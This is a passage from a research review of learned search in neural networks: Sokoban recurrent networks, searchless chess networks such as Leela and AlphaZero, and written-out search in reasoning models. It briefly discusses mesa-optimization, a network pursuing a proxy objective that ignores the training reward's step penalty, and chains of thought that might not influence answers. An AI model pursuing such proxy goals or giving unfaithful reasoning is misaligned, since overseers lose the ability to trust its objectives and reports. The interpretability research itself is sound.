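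The average gain from thinking steps was less than half of that. By this estimate, pacing on every level would lose points, but pacing on the levels where it helps most can gain them. The discount may also explain why a smaller penalty for standing still did not increase waiting overall, since the six-step pause would still lose about 0.6 points at half the usual step penalty.

The network probably doesn't compute any of this. A probe for whether the player was in a cycle did only modestly better than always predicting a cycle, so the network may not represent that it is pacing. Training could have just strengthened a tendency to wander when no path is strong. Taufeeque and colleagues never used a step penalty above 0.1 points, so we don't know how large a penalty would stop the pacing.

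The benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then kept growing for a while on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had developed better heuristics for when to think on medium levels. If so, further training replaced some of the forced thinking time on medium levels but not on hard ones.

### Is it search?

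In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They had seen it replace one plan with another, but had never seen it hold two plans at once with a value for each. Their probes could read the network's estimate of its total future reward very accurately, but the probes may have been counting the squares on the player's planned route, which almost determines that reward. They found no pattern in individual squares that matched the values of different plans.

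Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the network with A*, a search algorithm that uses a lower bound on the remaining distance. If the network worked like A*, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions, but the correlation was weak. As they acknowledged, this doesn't rule out other kinds of search, because different levels would be hard for a search with other heuristics.

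Bush and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They saw paths grow from several boxes and targets at once, and saw the network abandon blocked routes. In some levels it first assigned two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them elsewhere. They describe the procedure as a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two parts meet. Much of this evidence comes from examples in levels they designed by hand, so it doesn't show how often the network plans this way.

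The path channels provide the comparison that the 2024 study couldn't find. Two routes can be active at once, and the stronger one suppresses the other. The choice of route changes when researchers edit the activations. But a route's strength doesn't measure how good its outcome is in the usual sense, because it leaves out the route's length.

Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a level that offered one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with both routes partly built, each two squares short of the target, and it took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network took the shorter one. The network normally takes short routes only because paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects first.

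This doesn't seem a good reason to deny that the network searches. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest search algorithms, also finds short routes by spreading outward one step at a time and stopping when it reaches the goal. The network does something similar with extra heuristics, such as its preference for straight lines. There is good evidence that the network searches internally for the route of a single box.

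The evidence for search is much weaker for a whole level than for a single route. Much of Sokoban's difficulty is in ordering the pushes, since moving one box can block another. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does halfway through a route. A small change to an obstacle or to the player's position can also change the plan for no apparent reason. The network may search over orders of pushes, or it may use stored rules to choose the order and search only for routes.

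Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer with agency, which they say nobody had demonstrated before. They regard the strengths in the path channels as a learned measure of value, with positive values spreading from targets and negative ones from obstacles. This measure differs from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step. The difference does little harm on ordinary levels, where the network chooses short routes anyway. It also fits what Hubinger and colleagues expected, which is that a network with little running time will pursue a proxy that is easier to compute. Whether the network meets their definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on whether "this route connects a box to a target" counts as an objective represented inside it. That reading seems reasonable, but generous while the ordering of pushes remains unexplained.

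### Larger boards

As trained, the network can't play on a board of any other size, because its output stage accepts only a 10×10 grid. The recurrent layers work on any size because they use the same weights on every square. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore removed the output stage, which contains about 0.8 million of the 1.29 million weights. They replaced it with small probes that read the next move from the last layer, and left the recurrent layers unchanged. On medium-difficulty levels of the original size, the probes' moves matched the old output stage's 77.9% of the time.

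They tried the modified network on a public collection of levels:

| Board | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than 10×10 | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| Larger than 10 in one dimension | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| Larger than 10 in both dimensions | 484 | 64 (13%) |

The network's planning extends to some larger boards, but not reliably. The largest levels the modified network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels, and it needed 128 thinking steps for one of the larger levels. It also failed on more than half of the boards of ordinary size, so size isn't the only obstacle. The collection includes sets that the researchers themselves found difficult, and the probes lose some accuracy.

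A simpler test used zigzag corridors, where the route is long but obvious. The network solved these on boards up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it got. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that it failed because a path's activation weakens a little with each added square and fades out after 10 to 15 squares. Training had made the signal strong enough only for small boards, so extra thinking steps couldn't help.

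Manually multiplying the weights that update and maintain the recurrent layers' activations by 1.2 partly fixed this, letting the network solve zigzags up to 25×25. Rescaling also let it solve a 40×40 version of the level with the two dead-end walls. Without rescaling, it had solved that level at 20×20 but not at 30×30. (The paper gives the factor for the 40×40 board as 1.2 in one place and 1.4 in another.) Stronger scaling was unreliable. In one 40×40 example with a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

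The network had thus learned a procedure that works in principle on boards of any size, but its weights were tuned to the size it trained on. To make it work on larger boards, the researchers had to replace its output stage, and for very long routes they also had to rescale its weights.

### The feedforward network

For comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without recurrence on the same levels. It has more weights and layers than the recurrent network, but it has to compute its plan from scratch on every move.

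| | DRC(3,3) | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.29 million | 3.07 million |
| Main layers of computation per move | 9 | 27 |
| Carries a plan over to the next move | Yes | No |
| Ordinary test levels solved | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Medium levels solved | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Accuracy of a probe 50 moves ahead | At least 90% | 80% |

The two networks performed almost equally well on ordinary levels, but the recurrent one was clearly better on medium levels. It also learned faster. After 100 million training steps, it solved 47.9% of medium levels, while the feedforward network solved 18.6%.

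The feedforward network also represents a long plan. A probe on all its layers predicts future box moves about as well overall as the probe for DRC(3,3). The plan forms within a single pass, mostly in the early and middle layers, and doesn't improve from one move to the next. Neither thinking steps nor pacing can help this network, because the same board always produces the same activations.

A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore plan dozens of moves ahead in a puzzle like Sokoban, but it can't spend longer on a difficult level. It might plan by extending and pruning paths in a similar way, with each round in a separate layer, or by using rules for common arrangements of boxes and walls. Taufeeque and colleagues traced path channels only in the recurrent network and note that other designs may learn a different algorithm.

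## Chess networks that play without a search program

The feedforward Sokoban network has to form its whole plan in one pass through its layers. Chess networks without recurrence have the same limit in a much harder game, and many of them were trained on the results of a search. The same network can play with or without a search program, so researchers can measure how much of the search's strength the network has learned to reproduce without it. They can also examine the network's internal computation for signs that it has learned to search by itself.

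### How training turns search into weights

AlphaZero's network has two outputs, a policy that gives each legal move a probability and a value that estimates the result of the game (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021).

In each round, the tree search follows moves down from the current position until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated. It runs the network there once and averages the resulting value into its estimates for all the moves on the way down. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, works in nearly the same way. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule that its search uses at each step. It follows the move a with the largest value of

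Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found below the move so far, P(a) is the policy's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has followed it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The factor c grows slowly with the number of visits. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

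Suppose the policy gives a quiet move a probability of 0.70 and a knight sacrifice 0.05. After 100 rounds, the search has followed the quiet move 90 times, with an average value of 0.1, and the sacrifice 10 times, with an average of 0.4. (Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.) If c is 1.5, the quiet move scores about 0.22 and the sacrifice about 0.47, so the search follows the sacrifice next. If the sacrifice keeps its lead, it might end with 900 of 1,000 visits.

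Training then adjusts the weights to move the policy towards the visit counts and the value towards the final result of the game. The policy's probability for the sacrifice therefore moves from 0.05 towards 0.9. This resembles the regression that Amos describes, except that the solver also improves, because the better network guides the search in later games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training.

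Hubinger and colleagues expected that attaching a search program to a network would make the network less likely to learn search itself. But AlphaZero's training also creates pressure toward learned search, because the policy scores best when it predicts in one pass the result of a search over several hundred positions.

### Strength with and without the search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included Stockfish, their own transformer, and three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela. The first version played the policy's top move, the second ran the network on the position after each legal move and played the move with the best value, and the third used a tree search of 400 steps. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should take about 64% of the game points, and one rated 400 above should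 take about 91%.

| Player | Computing per move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | One forward pass | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value | One pass per legal move | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, tree search | 400 search steps | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy | One forward pass | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value | One pass per legal move | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, tree search | 400 search steps | 2,858 | 99.6% |
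| Transformer trained on Stockfish | One pass per legal move | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The tree search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Leela's policy alone is much stronger than AlphaZero's, so better training has put more of the playing strength into the weights, which is consistent with Jones's results on Hex. But Leela's policy alone is still weaker than AlphaZero with search.

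Researchers call all the players without tree search "searchless", but those that use the value output do a little explicit search. The network evaluates the position after each legal move, of which there are about 30 on average, and ordinary code outside the network compares the results. This comparison looks only one move ahead, but it adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Only the policy players choose a move in a single forward pass.

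A larger search keeps helping, though by less each time. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has a rating of 1,658 when it plays its policy's top move and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network, distilled from the original, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, so it was weaker than the original with a tenth as many. (These ratings come from a different set of opponents and aren't comparable with those in the table.)

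### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss's group tested how well a network could reproduce the results of a search without running one. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to do one after another. Their largest transformer, with 270 million weights and 16 layers, learned to predict which of 128 ranges contained Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move.

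The transformer can't have reached this strength by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that nobody has played before. Only 1.33% of the test puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. The transformer was still rated 412 points below Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

Another experiment compared smaller networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of weights. The network with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, the one with four solved 40.5%, the one with eight 79.5%, the one with sixteen 81.3% and the one with thirty-two 79.5%. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, so the individual figures are noisy, but adding layers seems to help up to a point. That would be expected if the layers carried out steps of a search, but also if they recognised simple patterns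 first and built complex ones from them.

The transformer sometimes fails to finish games that it is winning easily. If one move forces checkmate in three and another in five, both fall into its highest range of win probability, so it may start on one route and switch to the other on the next move. It keeps no record of its earlier plan, and it sometimes keeps switching until the position is no longer won. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked certain to win. The published rating therefore includes a little help from a chess engine that searches.

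The transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on Lichess. Its rating against other programs on the site was 2,299. The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference, including that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

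### Searchless play in 2026

Networks that move after a single pass have improved since then. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that BT4, then the project's latest network, solved more puzzles using its policy than DeepMind's best transformer solved by comparing every legal move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture behind Leela's current networks. Each of the 64 squares is a token, and the attention between squares depends partly on the whole position, so a rook's square can draw mainly on squares a rook's move away. This design added more than 100 points to the full engine's rating, and the engine went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

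In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski still used BT4 as the strongest network of this kind and tried to improve its play without search. They argue that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one, because the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't check what happens next. The training games also came from a much stronger player, the network with its search, so their positions differ from those the network reaches alone.

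The researchers therefore trained BT4 further on games in which both sides chose each move with a single pass through the network, and rewarded it based on the game results. A penalty stopped the new policy from dropping moves that the original policy had rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on forced mates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

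A control version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in games. Solving puzzles and playing well are evidently at least partly different skills. The tournament results above also support this, since Leela's policy and the Stockfish-trained transformer have almost equal ratings but solve 88.6% and 95.4% of the puzzles, respectively.

Miłosz and colleagues also avoid the word "grandmaster". The only results against humans come from fast online games and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100. Nobody has tested these networks at the slower speeds of classical chess. Even so, BT4 plays far better in one pass than most people can with minutes to think.

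### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network that finds a strong move in one pass could be judging the current position very well, or it could be working out what will happen next. To find out which, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a Leela network with 15 layers and about 100 million weights. They chose puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network found difficult, and that had one clearly best line of play. In such a line, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

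Because each square has its own column of activations, the researchers could test whether the square of a future move matters to the present one. They did this in three ways:

- **Activation patching.** They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations of one square with those from the altered board. The correct first move lost far more probability when they replaced the destination square of the third move than when they replaced most other squares.
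- **Removing attention.** One attention head in the thirteenth layer moves information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links between squares. Setting just this one link to zero had an unusually large effect on the choice of move.
- **Probing.** A simple probe could read the player's next move but one from the activations with 92% accuracy, in positions where Leela had found a single best line.

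Because the interventions affect the choice of move, the results are good evidence of look-ahead. They don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, because Jenner and colleagues picked positions where it should.

#### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth). Cruz still found effects there with patching and probes, but they were weaker, and the seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the look-ahead.

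The network relies on different heads for different kinds of tactics. The head from the thirteenth layer matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then strikes on another square, especially if the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer matters more in long lines without a checkmate. But the first head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. It seems to apply one reusable rule for linking a move to a later one, rather than a separate rule for each depth.

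Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves. Disrupting the network at the square of one line's follow-up move often made it more likely to choose the other line's first move. The network therefore uses information about more than one line, and later moves in a line affect which first move the network plays.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the whole computation in BT4. They replaced its layers with approximations made of features, such as one that responds to squares defended by an enemy rook. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most affected that move. On average the two lists shared 7% of their features, and only 1.6% when the network clearly favoured one move. Removing a feature had a much larger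 effect on later features for the same move than on those for its rival.

BT4 thus assesses its leading moves largely in parallel. The design of its output stage makes this less surprising, because that stage always computes a separate score for each move from the move's start and end squares, whatever the earlier layers do. Separate scores don't show that the network has computed what would happen after any of the moves.

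### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

In one position from the same study, BT4 missed an immediate checkmate. White could win by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn that played no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. They traced the low initial probability to features related to defence.

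Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of cases like this in the smaller network that Jenner's group had studied. To see what move the network would play if it stopped after a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed what remained to the normal output stage. This gives each layer its own policy, and the policies can play chess against one another.

| Layers used | Rating |
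|---|---|
| None, only the encoded board | 351 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 13 | 1,356 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| All 15 | 2,268 |

Most of the strength appears in the last four layers. The policies don't move steadily toward the final choice from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures. Later layers favoured a queen check that would have lost the queen, then a rook move, and the last two favoured the winning knight sacrifice. Each preference looks like a chess rule of thumb, and the rules become more sophisticated in later layers.

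In some puzzles, the correct move was the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. After applying the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers had 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 of these "forgotten" ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose.

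With so many intermediate policies, some would find the right move by luck. A layer that favors checks and captures will solve many puzzles for poor reasons, since most solutions are checks and captures. Sandmann's group therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move was again unusually important. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the single link from the third move to the first had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The effects were somewhat smaller than usual, but the network was clearly still looking ahead.

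#### A preference for safe moves

The correct move in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles starts a line that gives up material, at least for a time. In 68.3% of them the network plays a quiet move instead. To measure this tendency, the researchers took concepts such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish, which scores each of them with a hand-written formula. For a concept c, they computed the average change that a layer's policy would bring about,

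Δc = Σ π(m) × (c after move m − c now)

where π(m) is the layer's probability for the move and the sum covers all legal moves. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and making threats. The late layers increasingly favoured protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then edited the activations just before the last layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's output. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the edit. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The edited network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed, and failed 129 that the original had solved. Edits in random directions had much less effect.

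The result supports the idea that a preference for safety displaces the solution, but the 71.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Those puzzles had no solution to restore, so the edit must also make forcing moves more likely in general, and forcing moves are usually right in puzzles. In most forgotten puzzles, the solution is lost in the final step of the last layer. The correct move ranked first in about 44% of forgotten puzzles just before that layer, in 63.4% after its attention step, and in none after its remaining step.

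#### Was the training target wrong?

The network was trained to match the search's visit counts, not to solve puzzles, so its wrong moves might have been the ones the search would have favored. Sandmann's group checked by running the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle with its original settings. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move got the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solutions. They probably never did, and the network applied a preference that is sensible in ordinary games to positions where it is wrong.

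The researchers also varied the search program's budget and took its policy from either the last layer or the second-to-last layer. The table shows the share of puzzles in which the engine found the right first move.

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles, last layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Forgotten puzzles, layer before | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
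| Solved puzzles, last layer | 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Solved puzzles, layer before | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

### Stored preferences and computed solutions in one network

These results suggest that a network can search and apply rules at the same time. In Leela, look-ahead and stored preferences both contribute to each move's score, and Leela plays the move with the highest total. No part of the network selects between the two in a given position. Between the last two layers, the median probability of the correct move rises from 0.47 to 0.80 in solved puzzles but falls from 0.26 to 0.16 in forgotten ones.

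The preference helps a player with only one pass, because a sacrifice that doesn't work usually loses the game, and a look-ahead that fades after a few moves can't reliably tell good sacrifices from bad ones. Removing the last layer lowers the rating by about 600 points. Across the two sets of puzzles, the last layer's policy solves about 1,700 more than the previous layer's when the engine looks at a single position. With a budget of eight positions, the previous layer's policy solves about 1,500 more. The exact budget at which the order reverses means little, because it depends on the sizes of the two sets, which depend on the filters. But it makes sense that a stored preference is most useful when there is no search to check the alternatives, and that it hurts performance when there is.

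With a fixed compute budget, training a network to play in one pass should strengthen preferences that are right on average, even where the network has partly computed a better answer. The network could also learn exceptions, and the experiment by Miłosz and colleagues suggests how far such learning goes. In 71% of the puzzles that BT4 failed, the correct move was its second choice. Further training corrected how the network weighed moves it had already found. It could make a second choice the first, but it recovered no solution to which BT4 had given a probability below about 0.05.

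Researchers who find look-ahead in a chess network can't assume that the look-ahead controls the output, and a wrong move doesn't prove that the network failed to compute the right one.

### Search, look-ahead or pattern recognition?

Cruz concedes that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A pattern can include the squares of future moves. A network might recognise "queen and bishop both aim at h7, and only the king defends it" without following any moves. Disrupting h7 would still change its choice, and a probe might still find the square where the queen will land. The links between moves are reusable, and one line's follow-up affects the choice of another line. Both findings are evidence against a plain catalogue of such patterns, though a catalogue of fairly abstract patterns could perhaps produce them.

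The case for explicit search has a particular gap, which is the opponent. To search in chess, a player has to consider several replies to each candidate move and judge the move by the reply that is worst for the player:

value of a move = lowest value over the opponent's replies

Probes detect some information about the opponent's moves in Leela. But when the opponent's reply goes to a square that the other moves don't go to, patching that square has no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle that Cruz tested. Patching could miss information that the network spreads over many squares. Nobody has yet shown that the network compares two replies, and the puzzles are poorly suited to testing this because in most of them checks and captures leave the opponent little choice.

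The errors also suggest that search doesn't determine the final move. Nearly a quarter of the forgotten puzzles are checkmates in two moves, and BT4 did not clearly favour the winning move in a checkmate in one. Any search that looked one move ahead and recognised checkmate would have played it. The failures depend on the type of move, as expected if the network uses stored rules, but depth probably matters too, since BT4 misses 23% of mates in four.

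The best current description is that these networks look ahead along a few forcing lines and combine the results with many learned preferences. This falls between the two predictions for networks without recurrence. The networks do more than apply fixed rules to the present position, but their look-ahead consists of somewhat specialised parts, and nobody has found a general procedure that compares outcomes.

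A better test would use pairs of positions that differ in one defence. In both, a sacrifice wins against the obvious reply, but in one of them a second, quiet reply refutes it. A network that searches should rate the sacrifice lower where the refutation exists, and its activations should contain both replies, whereas a network that follows a single line should rate the sacrifice about equally in both positions. Erasing the refutation from the searching network's activations should then raise its rating of the sacrifice again. A network that recognises patterns might also pass when the defence is common, so the test would have to include defences that hardly ever occur in training games. If accuracy fell as the defence became rarer, but not as it took more moves to see, pattern recognition would be the better explanation.

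## Search written out as chain of thought

A language model can compare options in writing. It can try one approach, check it, drop it and try another, and people can read each step. By contrast, nobody has shown that a chess network compares two replies in its activations. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a language model has to use compute for its written search again on every query.

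### Three ways to spend compute on an answer

**Repeated sampling** runs the model several times on the same question. If each try is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent try has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 40% for ten tries, 92% for fifty and 99% for a hundred. If each try has a 0.1% chance, a hundred tries include a right answer less than 10% of the time.

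A system that generates a hundred answers still has to pick out a right one. Picking at random gives a 5% chance of success, the same as a single try. A majority vote works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer in 5% of tries and one particular wrong answer in 20%, more tries make a wrong vote more likely. If a checker instead accepts every right answer and one in ten of the wrong ones, an accepted answer is right about 34% of the time, however many tries there are. The formula gives the real success rate only with a perfect checker, such as a set of tests that catches every faulty program. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) adds that tries are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its misconceptions.

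**A search program** prompts the model for several possible next steps, scores the resulting partial solutions and continues from the best. A problem with six steps and four options at each step has 4,096 complete solutions. A program that keeps the best two partial solutions at each step has to score only 44 partial solutions. But if each step has a 90% chance of keeping the correct partial solution, the program keeps it through all six steps only 53% of the time. The program can use a fixed amount of compute for more branches, longer branches or better scores, and Zhao notes that the best mix depends on the task.

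**A long chain of thought** needs no outside program to decide when to branch or back up. Models learn to write such chains by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one problem. Each answer i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if its final result is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

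Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The intermediate steps don't affect the reward, so any habit that leads to more right answers, including backtracking, can become more common.

### From copied searches to reasoning models

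Early on, researchers taught models to search by training them on written-out searches. Searchformer, a 2024 transformer from Meta, learned from the steps A* took to solve mazes and Sokoban levels. After further training on shorter traces it had generated itself, it needed fewer search steps than A*. In Stream of Search, also from 2024, a small model learned from searches in a number game, including their dead ends. It solved more problems than a model trained only on correct solutions.

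Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that the best way to use a fixed amount of test-time compute depends on how hard the question is for the model. Revising one answer worked well on easy questions, while separate attempts or a search guided by a learned checker worked better on harder ones. Extra compute helped very little on the hardest questions.

The first widely known reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), made copied searches much less important. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Monte Carlo tree search as absent from DeepSeek-R1's training and unknown for o1.

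DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without example chains. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training but were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek gave R1 some example chains to start from. Reinforcement learning worked poorly on a model with 32 billion weights, and distillation from the larger model was much more effective. A later training recipe, DAPO, largely overcame this. Its developers reported more than 50% on the 2024 AIME competition from a 32-billion-weight model, and Wen and colleagues reached about 44% when they repeated the training.

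### Accuracy against effort in 2026

Many current models let the user choose how much reasoning to pay for. One is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model whose price per reasoning token falls as the requested effort rises. *Exstill* (2026) reports that increasing the model's effort from 25 to 100 raised its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. On AIME 2026, the average answer grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens.

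Better models can also use less text. At medium effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. This resembles the trade-off between training and search that Jones measured in Hex, although the two Claude models may differ in more than training compute.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a broader study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models with much larger token budgets than usual. The newest model was GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Models could submit any number of answers, and a run on a right-or-wrong task succeeded if any answer was right. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was right.

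The table shows the average gain from the larger budget. It also compares one long run with ten runs that each get a tenth of the tokens, where the ten count as a success if at least one succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
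| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains differ partly because the benchmarks' usual token budgets differ. The software benchmarks already allow millions of tokens, so a larger budget left less room for improvement. HealthBench usually allows few tokens, but a budget hundreds of times larger hardly helped, perhaps because its questions depend more on knowledge than on search. The FrontierMath figures are rough because they come from only 12 problems.

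The advantage of ten short runs depends on someone being able to pick out the successful one. This is clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, where submissions after the first added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even the 9.3 points are an overestimate, because they include right answers that the model later replaced with wrong ones.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, so they were apparently making better use of a single line of work. But without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended with tokens left because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

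*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 open models, each writing a single chain. Accuracy levelled off early on easier mathematics but at much higher compute on AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But each point in the comparison is a different model, so the results mix the effect of longer chains with that of better training.

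### What the chains contain

Researchers often sort the steps in these chains using four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues identified in 2025. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) defines them roughly as follows:

- **Verification:** the model checks a step against known rules or data.
- **Backtracking:** it returns to an earlier point to correct a mistake or try another route.
- **Subgoal setting:** it breaks the problem into smaller parts.
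- **Backward chaining:** it starts from the goal and works back to what it already knows.

Explicit search requires candidates, an evaluation of them and a choice between them, so the evidence for it is verification combined with backtracking. Setting subgoals and working backwards are forms of planning that need not involve comparing candidates. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a scheme for mapping the structure of reasoning chains, describes backtracking as often a depth-first search that returns to the last decision and explores an alternative. A chain counts as explicit search if it tries a substitution in an integral, rejects it as unproductive and then tries integration by parts, but not if it solves the integral at the first attempt and only checks the result.

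These searches are usually simpler than the tree searches used in chess. *ReasoningFlow* notes that most self-checks test whether a step is logically valid. Such a check accepts or rejects a candidate but doesn't rank it against others, so the model tends to keep the first candidate that passes.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares how three reasoning models solve the same mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking both check their work before answering. When an attempt fails, Gemini starts again with a different approach instead of branching from a step partway through. It also goes back to the start once after a mistaken check. All three chains of thought repeat themselves and contain steps that don't follow from the previous ones. The comparison covers early models and a single problem, so it shows that such searches occur but not how common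 they are.

A model could in principle write out a search that has no influence on its answer. Accuracy collapsed when He and colleagues erased the chains, which is evidence against this being generally true. But some of the checks in a chain could still have no effect on the answer, even if the answer depends on the chain as a whole.

### Does reinforcement learning create new procedures?

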